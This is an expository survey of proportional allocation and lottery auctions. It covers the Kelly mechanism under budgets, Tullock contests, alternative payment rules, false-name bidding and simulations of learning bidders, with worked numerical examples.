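
In *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations*, Caragiannis and Voudouris proved that equilibria achieve at least 36% of the maximum liquid welfare, even with private values or correlated bids. Christodoulou and colleagues raised this bound to 38%. In *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users*, Caragiannis and Voudouris later showed that the exact guarantee for fixed bids is 50%.

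The proof of the exact figure again looks for the worst game. In that game, all bidders except one spend their whole budgets, and would count for as much with no share at all. The remaining bidder has ample money and a linear valuation. Let m be the whole good's value to this bidder, x its share, and R the amount the others pay. The auction then keeps a fraction

(R + m × x) / (R + m)

In the example above, this is (1 + 2.76) / (1 + 5), or 63%. The actual figure is higher because the stronger bidder does need a tenth of the good to reach its cap.

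Under the Kelly mechanism with a price of 1, R is 1 − x and m is 1/(1 − x). The fraction is lowest when x is close to zero. The bidders with small budgets then hold nearly all of the good, and the bidder with money hardly bids because it values the good at about the going price. Giving that bidder the whole good would almost double liquid welfare.

Such losses can be an artefact of the measure. Suppose the good is worth 100 to a bidder with a budget of 0.98, and 1 to a rival with no budget limit. The stronger bidder bids 0.98, as it would with unlimited money, and gets 99% of the good. Ordinary welfare is 99% of the maximum. Liquid welfare is only 0.99 out of a maximum of 1.97, because it caps the stronger bidder's value at its budget. The bidder reaches that cap with about 1% of the good, so the other 98% it receives adds nothing.

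### No rule does much better

When bidders have ample budgets, a better rule can eliminate the loss. Caragiannis and Voudouris proved that when budgets are limited, every rule for n bidders has a price of anarchy of at least 2 − 1/n, measured in liquid welfare, if bidders can bid nothing and pay nothing.

The proof compares two games that the seller cannot tell apart. In the first, two bidders with ample money each value the good at 10, and the rule splits it, say evenly. In the second, one of the bidders instead values a share x at 5 + 10x and has a budget of 5. This bidder gets the extra 5 whatever it bids, so its incentives are unchanged. It can also still afford its payment, because nobody pays more than 5 for a share worth 5. The same bids are therefore an equilibrium of both games. In the second game, the bidder with the budget contributes 5 to liquid welfare with or without a share,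 so liquid welfare is 10 at equilibrium and 15 if the other bidder gets everything. With n bidders, somebody gets at most 1/n of the good, and the same steps give a ratio of 2 − 1/n.

Asking bidders to declare their budgets, or to submit any number of other figures, does not help, because they would still behave identically in both games. This argument does not apply to a seller who already knows the budgets, but a similar one shows that even such a seller cannot guarantee more than 75%.

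The Kelly mechanism is therefore almost the best possible when there are many bidders with budgets. Budgets reverse its ranking against Sanghavi and Hajek's discount for the highest bidder, which guarantees 87.5% of optimal welfare for two bidders with ample money but only a third with budgets. Their rule charges the lower bidder twice the higher bid per unit. If a bidder with a budget of 1 bids all of it, a rival who values the good at just under 2 stays out, and liquid welfare is 1 when it could be nearly 3.

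With exactly two bidders, the Kelly mechanism keeps 50%, and the limit is 67%. Caragiannis and Voudouris designed one rule that keeps 56% and charges each bidder its bid, and another that keeps 65% and charges each bidder the ratio of its bid to its rival's.

Caragiannis and colleagues list budgets as an open problem for their α-proportional mechanism. The formula above suggests an answer for fixed bids. Under their mechanism, R is p(1 − x) and m is p(1 + αx/(1 − x)), where p is the price. For every α up to 1, the fraction kept is then at least one half and approaches one half as x approaches zero, so lowering α would not change the worst case.

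### Automated bidders in advertising

Online advertisers increasingly use software that bids for them in many separate auctions, following a goal and limits they set. *Efficiency of Proportional Mechanisms in Online Auto-Bidding Advertising* (Nguyễn, 2026) studies the proportional rule in this setting. Some bidders maximise value minus payment, as in the rest of the theory, some maximise value alone, such as the number of clicks, and some maximise a mixture of the two. Each bidder has a budget and a return-on-spend limit, which requires its total value to be at least its total payment.

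A bidder's objective greatly affects its bid. Facing a rival bid of 1.11, a bidder who values the good at 10 and maximises value minus payment bids 2.22. A bidder that maximises value alone raises its bid to 8.89, where its payment equals the value of its share.

Nguyễn proved that the Kelly mechanism keeps at least half the best liquid welfare for any mix of value maximisers and ordinary bidders. The proof for a single good uses the fact that a bidder with share x and money to spare raises its bid unless U'(x)(1 − x) is at most B, the sum of the bids. If its valuation U is concave, any other share y is therefore worth at most U(x) + yB to it. A bidder who has spent its whole budget already contributes as much as it can to liquid welfare. Summing over the bidders, the best liquid welfare is at most the equilibrium's plus B, and B is at most the equilibrium's liquid welfare because nobody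 pays more than its value or its budget.

The first-price auction does much worse under the same limits. According to Nguyễn, its price of anarchy for n value maximisers is n.

Nguyễn's result covers many goods at once and all concave valuations, but only when bids are fixed and each is a best reply to the others. The guarantee fails in the 100-link example, which has private values but satisfies all the other conditions, so it cannot extend to private values without a restriction such as subadditivity. This gap is serious for advertising, where one advertiser's software has no information about what a click is worth to another.

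The paper also proposes a payment rule that lowers the price of anarchy to 1 + ε, where the seller can choose any ε of at least 1/(n − 1). With 11 bidders, ε can be 0.1, which guarantees about 91% of the optimal liquid welfare. Each bidder pays an ESPA payment, under which the marginal price per unit of the good is the same g(B) for everyone, plus a charge that depends only on the rivals' bids. The optimal liquid welfare is then at most the equilibrium liquid welfare plus g(B). The charge makes total payments equal g(B)/ε. Since total payments are at most the equilibrium liquid welfare, g(B) is at most ε times that welfare.

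Nguyễn explains that this is consistent with the limit of 2 − 1/n because the new payments can exceed the bids, which the impossibility result does not allow. To keep payments within bids, Nguyễn offers a second version that also assumes a publicly known number W that no bid exceeds. The seller subtracts 1/((n − 1)ε) from each bid, sets negative results to zero, divides by nW, and applies the same payment formula to the result.

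The explanation does not quite fit, because Caragiannis and Voudouris's proof never compares payments with bids. What it needs is that bidders can stay out for free and that the game with identical bidders has an equilibrium. Nguyễn's payment fails on both counts. Simplifying the formula shows that a bidder with share x_i pays

(1 − x_i) × g(B) / ((n − 1)ε)

so the bidder with the smallest share pays the most, and one that bids nothing pays more than anybody. The second version has the same flaw, since its formula still charges bidders whose bids fall below the threshold.

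The mechanism may have no equilibrium, which is a bigger problem. Suppose three bidders with ample budgets each value the good at 10, and ε is one half. At an equilibrium, g(B) would have to be at least 10, since otherwise they would all want to bid more. The payments would then add up to at least 20 for a good worth 10, which the return-on-spend limits forbid. So there is no equilibrium. The paper's existence proof does not cover bidders who have no bid that meets their limits. Equilibrium also fails to exist whenever ε is below 1, valuations are linear and the bidder who values the good most has money left. The improvement on 50% therefore applies only where the strongest bidders have exhausted their budgets, or where their valuations flatten out well before they get the whole good.

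## Theory of a single indivisible item: winning with probability proportional to the bid

Economists studied all-pay lotteries for a single item well before Kelly's work on networks. In 1980 Gordon Tullock used one to model rent-seeking, in which people spend money and effort to win a privilege such as a monopoly licence.

### Tullock's contest

If the prize is worth v_i to contestant i, who bids b_i, its average payoff is

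v_i × b_i / (b_1 + ... + b_n) − b_i

A bidder with a linear valuation has the same expected payoff under the Kelly mechanism as in this lottery. *On The Robustness of Price-Anticipating Kelly Mechanism* (2016) treats Tullock's formula as the special case of a Kelly-type model in which all utilities are linear. The lottery therefore has one equilibrium, where expected welfare is at least 75% of the highest value any bidder places on the item.

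With P for the sum of the bids, the equilibrium condition is v_i(1 − x_i) = P, where x_i is now a chance of winning. Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden (2026), in *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions*, state the solution as

x_i = 1 − P/v_i, or zero if v_i is below P

The chances must add up to 1, which fixes P. If everyone takes part, P is (n − 1) divided by the sum of the 1/v_i. Values of 10 and 5 give P = 1/0.3 = 3.33, as before. A third bidder with a value of 2 would stay out, because 2 is below 3.33, but one with a value of 4 would enter and raise P to 3.64. The three bidders' chances would then be 64%, 27% and 9%.

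Tullock asked how much of the prize's value the contestants waste in competing for it. With n contestants who all value the prize at v, the formula gives total spending of (n − 1)v/n, so ten contestants together spend 90% of what the prize is worth. In a lobbying contest that money may buy nothing useful, but in an auction it is revenue for the seller.

Contestants may also differ in their cost per unit of bid, which *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) denotes c_i for contestant i. Dividing the contestant's payoff by c_i shows that it bids as if its value were v_i/c_i. The 75% guarantee then no longer holds. Suppose one contestant values the prize at 10 and has a cost of 10 per unit of bid, while a rival values it at 2 and has a cost of 1. They bid as if their values were 1 and 2, so the first wins a third of the time, and average welfare is 4.67 out of a possible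 10, before subtracting the cost of the bids.

The lottery also differs from an ordinary all-pay auction, in which the highest bid always wins and everyone pays their bid. Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Tang (2015), in *On the Efficiency of All-Pay Mechanisms*, show that this auction achieves at least 84% of the maximum welfare for a single item. Its bidders have to randomise, since a rival could narrowly outbid any predictable bid. With values of 10 and 5, the stronger bidder chooses a bid uniformly at random between 0 and 5, and the weaker one stays out half the time and otherwise does the same. The stronger bidder wins 75% of the time, welfare is 8.75 and the seller earns 3.75 on average. Sanghavi and Hajek's discount produces the same figures for these two bidders. The lottery produces lower welfare and revenue, but each bidder in it has a single best bid.

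### Charging the winner for everybody

Most people dislike paying for something they did not get, and the seller can avoid charging the losers without changing any incentive. Nguyễn describes a general conversion from shares to lotteries in which the seller charges only the winner and divides the winner's usual payment by its chance of winning. Under the Kelly mechanism the payment is b_i and the chance is b_i/P, so the winner pays P, the sum of all the bids, which is the mechanism's price for the whole item.

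If the winner pays the sum of all bids, P, and the losers pay nothing, bidder i still pays b_i on average, since it pays P with probability b_i/P. Risk-neutral bidders therefore bid as before and the seller still collects P for certain, but the bidders face less risk. With values of 10 and 5, the stronger bidder in the usual lottery gains 7.78 two thirds of the time and loses 2.22 otherwise. If the winner pays the sum, that bidder gains 6.67 two thirds of the time and otherwise breaks even. Its average gain is 4.44 in both cases.

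At equilibrium the winner never pays more than its value, because P = v_i(1 − x_i) is below v_i for everyone who takes part. Away from equilibrium the winner can pay more than its value, since a bidder who offers 1 and beats a rival's 100 owes 101. Even at equilibrium, the price can exceed a bidder's budget. For example, if the stronger bidder has only 3 to spend, it can afford its bid of 2.22 but not the price of 3.33. Nguyễn points out that spending limits hold only on average after the conversion.

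Garimidi and colleagues list this danger as a drawback of Tullock contests, however the seller collects payment. Any bid loses money on average if rival bids are high enough, so a newcomer has to predict its rivals' bids before it can bid safely, which is hard if values are private. *Crowdsourcing with Tullock contests* (2017) reports that Tullock contests with private values generally have no closed-form solution, and that the first proof that an equilibrium exists appeared only in 2008, for two players. People in laboratory experiments also tend to bid above the equilibrium.

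### Only the winner pays its own bid

Suppose instead that the winner pays what it bid and the losers pay nothing. If w is the sum of the rival bids, a bidder with value v and bid b has an average payoff of

(v − b) × b / (b + w)

A higher bid improves the chance of winning and reduces the gain from it. The slope of the payoff is zero when b² + 2bw = vw, and adding w² to both sides gives

b = √(w(w + v)) − w

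*Quasi-Proportional Mechanisms* gives this formula and proves that the equilibrium is unique. A bidder always bids less than half their value, because w(w + v) is less than (w + v/2)².

For values of 10 and 5, the two equations give bids of 2.85 and 1.88. The stronger bidder wins 60% of the time, down from 67% when everyone pays, and welfare is 8.01. The bids add up to 4.73, more than under the Kelly mechanism, but the seller collects only the winner's bid, which averages 0.602 × 2.85 + 0.398 × 1.88 = 2.46.

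With n bidders who all value the item at v, each faces w = (n − 1)b. Substituting this into b² + 2bw = vw gives (2n − 1)b = (n − 1)v, so each bids, and the seller earns,

(n − 1)v / (2n − 1)

The equilibrium bid is v/3 with two bidders and approaches v/2 as the number of bidders grows. With many bidders, each one's chance of winning is nearly proportional to its own bid, so it maximises roughly b(v − b) and bids about half its value.

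### A truthful payment

The seller can also look for a payment under which every bidder does best to bid its true value. Roger Myerson showed in 1981 that such a payment exists whenever a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning. If a bid of zero costs nothing, only one payment works:

payment = b × x(b) − (the area under x(z) for z between 0 and b)

where x(z) is the chance of winning with a bid of z. Here x(z) = z/(z + w), which can be written as 1 − w/(z + w), so the area is b − w ln((b + w)/w). Subtracting it from b²/(b + w) leaves

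w ln((b + w)/w) − bw/(b + w)

*Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formula, with added weights for relevance, for adverts placed in text written by a language model.

A bidder can check that bidding its value is optimal without knowing Myerson's theorem. Let b be its bid, v its value and w the sum of the other bids. Raising b slightly adds w/(b + w)² to the chance of winning and bw/(b + w)² to the payment, per unit of increase. The net gain is (v − b)w/(b + w)², which is positive when b is below v and negative when b is above v. This holds for every positive w, so the bidder doesn't need to predict its rivals' bids.

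With values of 10 and 5, the stronger bidder pays 5 ln 3 − 3.33 = 2.16 on average and the weaker one pays 10 ln 1.5 − 3.33 = 0.72. The seller earns 2.88. The bidders win with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, as at the Kelly equilibrium, so welfare is the same and only the payments differ.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues also found a way to run this auction without a logarithm. The seller multiplies each bid by a random factor, and the highest product wins. The factors are drawn from a distribution that makes each bidder's chance of winning proportional to its bid. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won with those factors. For any given set of factors, this is a second-price auction on rescaled bids, so bidding truthfully is optimal for every draw, not only on average.

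For each bidder, the auction works as if the seller drew a secret price that is at most z with probability z/(z + w), where w is the sum of the other bids. The bidder wins if its bid is at least the price, and then pays the price, so it never pays more than it bid. If it loses, it pays nothing.

### Which payment earns the most

The ranking of the three payments depends on how far apart the bidders' values are. The table gives the seller's average income, with a second-price auction for comparison.

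| Values | Everyone pays | Winner pays its bid | Truthful payment | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | 3.33 | 2.46 | 2.88 | 5 |
| 10 and 10 | 5.00 | 3.33 | 3.86 | 10 |
| Ten bidders at 10 | 9.00 | 4.74 | 4.82 | 10 |
| 100 and 1 | 0.99 | 6.06 | 3.63 | 1 |

When n bidders each value the item at v, the seller earns the most if everyone pays their bid, win or lose. The payments that make truthful bidding optimal add up to (n − 1)v × (n ln(n/(n − 1)) − 1), which approaches v/2 for large n. The limit is half of v because a small bidder's chance of winning rises almost in a straight line with its bid. The bidder's gain is the area under that line, about half of what its chance is worth to it, and it pays the other half.

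The last row reverses the order. If everyone pays, a bidder with value 1 facing a rival with value 100 bids only about 0.01, since it would almost certainly lose the money, and the rival then needs to bid only 0.98. If only the winner pays, the weaker bidder bids 0.48, and the stronger one bids 6.48 to reduce its risk of missing an item worth 100. Welfare is 99 when everyone pays and 93 when only the winner pays.

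This case motivates *Quasi-Proportional Mechanisms*. A second-price seller who knew that one bidder had a value near 100 would set a reserve price, the lowest price it will accept, but without that knowledge a reserve may leave the item unsold. A winner-pays lottery always sells, and its income grows as the square root of the ratio between the two values. If the chances of winning are instead proportional to the square roots of the bids, income grows as the two-thirds power of that ratio. However, *Revenue-Maximizing Mechanism Design for Quasi-Proportional Auctions* (2015) reports that, without reserve prices or knowledge of the values, the seller's income as a fraction of the highest value must fall toward zero as the ratio grows.

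The advantage also disappears when there are many low-value bidders. If one bidder has a value of 100 and a great many have a value of 1, each low-value bidder's bid approaches 0.5 when only the winner pays. One of them nearly always wins, so the seller earns about 0.5, compared with 1 in a second-price auction.

### What truthfulness can cost in welfare

Crowds hurt welfare too. Under the truthful payment each bidder wins with probability proportional to its true value, so average welfare is the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values. Take the highest value as 1. For any given total of the other values, the sum of squares is smallest when they are all equal, so the worst case has n − 1 rivals with the same value x, and welfare is

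(1 + (n − 1)x²) / (1 + (n − 1)x)

Chawla and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality*, use this example to show that the loss grows with the square root of the number of bidders. The exact minimum follows from setting the slope to zero, which gives (n − 1)x² + 2x − 1 = 0, or x = 1/(1 + √n). At that point welfare equals 2x, so the worst case is

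2 / (1 + √n)

For two bidders this is 83%, the same as the worst two-bidder case under the Kelly mechanism. For nine bidders it is 50%, and it falls towards zero as the number of bidders grows.

With 100 bidders, the worst case for honest bidding has one value of 1 and 99 values of 1/11. The 99 lower bids add up to 9, so the strongest bidder wins only 10% of the time, and welfare is 2/11, or 18% of the best possible. At the Kelly equilibrium for the same bidders, the bids total P = 99/1090 ≈ 0.0908. Each weak bidder's value is 0.0909, barely above P, so each bids almost nothing. The strongest bidder wins 91% of the time, and welfare is 92% of the best possible.

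The winner-pays rule does no better than the truthful one here. It gives bids of 0.47 for the strongest bidder and 0.045 for each of the others, and welfare of 18%. Under both rules a losing bid costs nothing, so a weak bidder has no reason to stay out. When everyone pays, a weak bidder has to weigh a small chance of winning against the cost of the bid.

A steeper rule reduces the loss. If chances are proportional to the fourth power of the values, the winner's expected value with 100 bidders is at least 56% of the highest value. But Chawla and Jagadeesan note that the guarantee of every rule that makes chances proportional to some fixed function of the values falls to zero as bidders are added.

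Chawla and Jagadeesan's own solution, inverse proportional allocation, shows that truthfulness is not the cause of the problem. The seller first assigns the whole item to each of the n bidders, then takes back the excess n − 1 in proportion to some decreasing function of their values. If the function is 1/v and nobody's chance reaches zero, bidder i wins with probability 1 − P/v_i, where P is (n − 1) divided by the sum of the 1/v_j, which is the Kelly equilibrium. One rule in this family has a guarantee of exactly 75%, however many advertisers take part. Each bidder's chance rises with their bid, so Myerson's formula gives a truthful payment for this rule.

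A seller can therefore get both honest bids and the Kelly guarantee by computing the equilibrium for the bidders. Applying the proportional formula directly to honest values does not achieve both. The rule that does is more complicated, and Garimidi and colleagues doubt that bidders would follow complicated truthful payments, since many people fail to bid honestly even in a second-price auction.

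### Bidding under false names

An online seller often cannot tell whether ten accounts belong to ten people or to one. Computer scientists call the extra accounts Sybils, and a rule is Sybil-proof if nobody gains by creating them.

Garimidi and colleagues prove that splitting a bid changes nothing when every bidder pays its bid, just as under the α-proportional rule. Splitting also changes nothing if the winner pays the sum of all bids, because that sum stays the same.

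The other two payments fail. Suppose a bidder offers 1 and its rivals offer 1 in total, so its chance of winning is one half. It would have the same overall chance if it entered under ten names and bid 0.1 under each.

| Payment rule | Average payment, one name | Average payment, ten names |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays its bid | 1 | 1 |
| Winner pays the sum of the bids | 1 | 1 |
| Winner pays its own bid | 0.5 | 0.05 |
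| Truthful payment | 0.193 | 0.025 |

In the truthful case, each of the ten names faces rival bids totaling 1.9, including those from the bidder's other names, and pays 1.9 ln(2/1.9) − 0.095 = 0.0025. The payment for a small bid b is about b²/(2w), so halving a bid cuts its payment to roughly a quarter. With m names, the total payment is about 1/(4m), which approaches zero as m grows.

The bidder can then raise its total bid at almost no cost. If it bids 0.099 under each of 1,000 names, against a rival bid of 1, it wins 99% of the time and pays about 0.05 on average. It would pay 3.62 on average for the same chance under a single name.

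*Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2019) lists protection against such splitting as an advantage of proportional rules, because several small bids never have a better chance of winning than one large one. This is true, but it leaves out the payment, which is where the bidder gains from splitting.

*On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* (Pan, Mazorra and colleagues, 2024) proved that the second-price auction, with ties broken at random, is the only truthful and Sybil-proof auction that always allocates the item, treats bidders alike and charges nothing for a bid of zero. The truthful lottery therefore cannot be made Sybil-proof without giving up one of these other properties.

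The proof starts with a bidder whose value is u and n − 1 rivals with a lower value v. If the bidder adds a false name that bids v, symmetry gives that name 1/n of the chance that the bidder would otherwise lose. The name pays at most v times its chance of winning, so it earns the bidder at least (u − v)/n times the chance of losing. To make false names unprofitable, the rule must cut the bidder's payoff by at least this much whenever one more such rival arrives. The payoff is finite, but the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. The chance of losing must therefore come arbitrarily close to zero as rivals are added, so the bidder's payoff against even one rival is at least u − v.

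Now let a single rival's value v vary uniformly between 0 and u. Any truthful rule that treats the two bidders alike and always allocates the item gives the bidder with value u an average payoff of u/2. The average of u − v is also u/2, which leaves no slack, so the payoff must equal u − v, the same as in a second-price auction. Pan and colleagues extend the argument to more bidders by induction.

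Each way around the theorem has a drawback. The Kelly mechanism is not truthful. Pan and colleagues describe a truthful, Sybil-proof lottery in which each bidder's proportional chance is halved once for every bidder present. With two bidders, the item goes unallocated three quarters of the time. They also show that a lottery among bidders above a threshold can work if using false names only has to be unprofitable on average, assuming everyone else is honest and uses one name.

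### Why exactly proportional

Other all-pay rules also resist false names. If chances are proportional to the squares of the bids, splitting a bid lowers the chance of winning, but bidders can gain by pooling their money. Two bidders who offer 1 each against a rival's 2 win a sixth of the time each, or a third together, while a pooled bid of 2 wins half the time. If chances are proportional to the square roots of the bids, splitting a bid raises the chance of winning. Against a rival's 4, a single bid of 4 wins half the time, and four bids of 1 win two thirds of the time.

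In *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019) studied how a digital currency should divide a fixed reward among computers according to the work each contributes. They proved that the proportional rule is the only one that treats contributors alike, hands out the whole reward, and gives no gain from splitting into several accounts or from pooling. The pooling condition covers pools that share the reward in proportion to contributions, and requires that no such pool make all its members better off.

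The theorem assumes risk-neutral contributors. If they dislike risk, they gain from pooling even under the proportional rule, because half the reward from two chances varies less than the full reward from one. Chen and colleagues show that no lottery that pays out anything can then satisfy all the conditions. If the reward itself can be split, doing so satisfies the conditions again.

### Several identical items

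Christodoulou and colleagues adapt the Kelly mechanism to selling m identical units, such as six concert tickets, a case between a single item and a perfectly divisible good. Every bidder pays its bid, and the seller calculates each bidder's proportional share of the m units. The bidder receives the whole-number part of that share for certain and one more unit with probability equal to the remaining fraction.

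Suppose three bidders' shares of six units are 2.5, 1.6 and 1.9. The seller cannot round each share with a separate coin toss, because the units might not add up to six. It can instead choose at random among three complete allocations: 3, 2 and 1 units with probability 0.1, 3, 1 and 2 with probability 0.4, and 2 units each with probability 0.5. The first bidder then gets 2.5 units on average, the second 1.6 and the third 1.9. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that such a lottery always exists.

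If each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before, the bidder's average value is a concave curve of straight segments joining the values for whole units. The bidders therefore play the same game as in the Kelly mechanism for a divisible good. Christodoulou and colleagues conclude that the game has a single equilibrium, and that the 75% guarantee holds and is exact. The best guarantee then known for the usual multi-unit auctions, in which bidders pay either a common price or their own bids, was 63%.

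Raffling each unit separately would give each bidder the same number of units on average as the careful rounding does, but the number would vary much more. If two bidders make equal bids for two tickets and each needs only one, the rounding method always gives them one each. Two separate raffles would give both tickets to the same person half the time, wasting one.

### Reasons to want a lottery

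Sellers who choose a lottery over a second-price auction usually want something besides welfare and income.

One aim of the proportional rule is to keep small differences in bids from fully deciding the outcome. Chawla and Jagadeesan consider two equally qualified people, Alice and Bob, and two job adverts. If one advertiser values Alice slightly more and the other values Bob slightly more, the highest-bid rule shows each person only one of the adverts, and only Bob might see the one for the better job. Under the proportional rule, if every advertiser's values for the two people are within a factor λ of each other, their chances of seeing any given advert differ by at most (λ − 1)/(λ + 1). A 10% difference in values then changes the chance by at most about five percentage points.

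Hajiaghayi and colleagues justify the rule on the grounds that it maximises the sum, over all bidders, of each bidder's value multiplied by the logarithm of their chance of winning. This is Kelly's network problem with values in place of payments. Maximising this sum gives every bidder some chance of winning.

Other sellers want to spread access or power. Pan and colleagues mention organisers who underprice event tickets so that devoted fans with little money can get some, and blockchains that randomly choose who may add the next block so that no single participant can censor the rest. False names can undermine both aims. Ticket touts, for example, use them to get round purchase limits.

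A buyer can use a lottery to keep several suppliers in business. Garimidi and colleagues argue that a sole supplier can raise its price, has little reason to cut its costs and leaves the buyer without a supplier if it fails. In their version, the buyer offers a reward, suppliers bid for shares of the work and the reward, and the buyer deducts the bids from its payment. Winning is worth the reward minus the supplier's cost. If the job costs one supplier 1 and another 2, a reward of 3 makes the values 2 and 1. The cheaper supplier does two thirds of the work, the total cost is 1.33, and the buyer pays 2.33. A reward of 11 makes the split nearly even, at 53/47, but the buyer pays 6.26.

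Picking the winner at random can also raise the seller's income. Feffer and Tokarski (2026), in *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms*, note that for some distributions of values, the auction that earns the most has to do this. That auction treats all bids within a certain range as ties, so it is not a proportional lottery. Feffer and Tokarski suggest that sellers avoid such auctions because bidders know the standard formats and would have to learn a new way to bid.

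## Simulations: learning bidders and adverts in AI-written answers

A bidder in a proportional auction that does not know its rivals' valuations cannot work out the equilibrium bids in advance, so it has to learn by bidding, looking at the result and adjusting. Researchers have simulated this process with software bidders. Others have simulated a newer use of the proportional rule, selling mentions in answers that a language model writes.

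### Bidding for bandwidth, round after round

In *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games*, Younes Ben Mazziane and colleagues study a repeated Kelly auction with a new unit of the good in each round. Each bidder sees its own share but not its rivals' valuations or individual bids. It can calculate the sum of all the bids by dividing its own bid by its share.

The motivating case is a mobile network whose owner splits bandwidth among tenants, such as operators that have customers but no masts. A tenant with N customers wants proportional fairness among them, so it maximises the sum of the logarithms of their data rates. Each rate is proportional to the tenant's bandwidth B, so the sum is N ln B plus a term that depends only on how the tenant schedules its own customers. A share x of the bandwidth is therefore worth a ln x to the tenant, up to a constant, with a = N.

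With these valuations the equilibrium condition U'(x)(1 − x) = p becomes a(1 − x)/x = p, so each share is a/(a + p). If one tenant has a = 2 and another has a = 1, the price is √2 and the shares are 58.6% and 41.4%, while the efficient split is two thirds to one third. The 75% guarantee does not apply, because the logarithm of a share is negative. The loss can still be measured in bandwidth. It is the same as the loss from making the link 1.4% smaller and splitting it efficiently.

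### Three ways to adjust a bid

The simplest rule is best response. The bidder assumes that its rivals will repeat their last total, s, and picks the bid that would be best against it:

b = (√(s² + 4as) − s) / 2

Suppose two bidders both have a = 100 and one opens with 400. The other responds with 82.8, the first then bids 58.6, and the next two bids are 52.7 and 50.9, approaching the equilibrium bid of 50.

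Online gradient descent changes the bid more cautiously. After each round the bidder calculates the slope of its payoff at the bid it made, which is a/b − a/(b + s) − 1. For a bid of 20 against 50 the slope is 2.57, so a slightly higher bid would have increased its payoff, and the bidder raises its bid by some multiple of 2.57. Dual averaging adds up the slopes from all rounds so far and makes the bid a multiple of that total, so early rounds keep their influence.

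In the long run, gradient descent and dual averaging are guaranteed to earn on average at least as much as the best fixed bid, whatever the rivals do. Best response has no such guarantee, because if a rival alternated between high and low bids, a best responder would always be reacting to the rival's previous bid.

Ben Mazziane and colleagues proved that the bids converge to the equilibrium when everyone uses the same rule and has logarithmic valuations. For the two slope-based rules, the key step is to take each bidder's equilibrium bid minus its current bid, multiply by the slope of the bidder's payoff, divide by a, and add up over all the bidders. The total is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium, so the slopes point towards the equilibrium on balance. The same property shows that there is only one equilibrium, even when bidders have budgets. For gradient descent, the steps also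 have to shrink over time, but slowly enough that the bids do not stall before reaching the equilibrium. Steps proportional to 1/t meet this condition, but the more usual 1/√t narrowly fails it.

The convergence proof for best response needs a minimum bid, because a bidder reacts very strongly to small changes when its rivals bid almost nothing. With a = 100, the formula requires a minimum of about 12 for two bidders and 14 for twenty. Ben Mazziane and colleagues say this minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but under their formula it shrinks only as 1/√n. The condition is stricter than necessary, and in the simulations the bids converged with a minimum of 1.

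### How quickly the bids settle

Each simulation ran for 3,000 rounds from random opening bids, with a = 100 and a budget of 400 for every bidder. The table gives the number of rounds before every bid was within 0.00001 of the best response to the other bids.

| Rule | 2 bidders | 10 bidders | 20 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Gradient descent, shrinking steps | 37 | 19 | 20 |
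| Gradient descent, fixed steps | 122 | 240 | 252 |
| Dual averaging, fixed steps | 195 | 311 | 330 |
| Dual averaging, shrinking steps | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 |

The best-response formula explains why that rule speeds up as bidders join. If n identical bidders are all slightly off the equilibrium in the same direction, one round of best responses cuts the error to 1/(n + 1) of its size, which is a third for two bidders and an eleventh for ten.

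Differences between bidders can slow learning a great deal. With twenty bidders, gradient descent with shrinking steps took 1,811 rounds instead of 20 rounds when a fell by 5 from one bidder to the next. Ben Mazziane and colleagues call the overall effect of these differences limited, which is fair for best response and the fixed-step rules but not for gradient descent with shrinking steps.

Slow convergence did not reduce the bidders' payoffs much. Dual averaging with shrinking steps never settled precisely, but bidders using it earned about as much as those using the fixed-step version. A payoff curve is nearly flat around its peak, so a slightly wrong bid earns nearly the best payoff.

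### When bidders use different rules

No proof covers populations that mix rules, and in the simulations such populations often did not reach the equilibrium. With ten identical bidders, when one or eight used best response and the rest used a slope-based rule, bids settled down but apparently not at the equilibrium. When nine used best response, the remaining bidder's bids oscillated indefinitely, and its payoff repeatedly fell far below the equilibrium level. Mixtures of gradient descent and dual averaging converged only if at least a fifth of the bidders used each rule.

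Average payoffs stayed between 0.64 and 0.67, against 0.655 at the equilibrium. On this scale, 0 is the worst payoff that any combination of bids could produce and 1 is the best, a span of about 760 in money, so a gap of 0.015 is worth about 11. Ben Mazziane and colleagues describe the deviation as small, but a bidder who pays 90 at the equilibrium would notice a difference of about 11.

Every simulated bidder also knew its own valuation exactly, and that valuation stayed fixed for the whole run. A real tenant's valuation would change as it gained and lost customers, so its equilibrium bid would change while the tenant was still searching for it.

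### Linear valuations and steeper rules

The test that Ben Mazziane and colleagues use to prove convergence fails for linear valuations, where the game is a Tullock contest. Older results partly fill this gap. Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav proved in 2009 that if every bidder uses a method that does as well as the best fixed bid in the long run, each bidder's average payoff approaches its equilibrium payoff, although the bids themselves could keep changing. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg later proved that the bids converge under fictitious play, in which each bidder responds to all of its rivals' past behaviour, not only the last round.

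Convergence is less reliable in first-price auctions. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (2021) covers bidders who favour bids that have done well on average so far. Their bids almost surely converge to an equilibrium if at least three bidders share the highest value, but may never converge if only one bidder has it, which is the ordinary case. A tiny change in a bid can win or lose the whole item in a first-price auction, but it changes a bidder's share only slightly under the proportional rule.

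The α-proportional mechanism lies between the two, with shares proportional to the bids raised to the power 1/α. Caragiannis and colleagues tested it with a learning method called Hedge. Each bidder gives every bid from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, a weight that grows exponentially with the payoff the bid would have earned so far. The bidder then picks a bid at random in proportion to the weights. In runs with five bidders, the most that anyone could have gained by switching bids fell towards zero.

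The choice of α made almost no difference to average welfare when all valuations came from the same distribution. It mattered when one bidder's value was between 0.9 and 1 and the others' were below 0.1. In that case, with ten bidders and linear valuations, average welfare was 0.92 for α = 0.1, 0.88 for α = 1/4, 0.81 for α = 1/2 and 0.50 for the Kelly mechanism.

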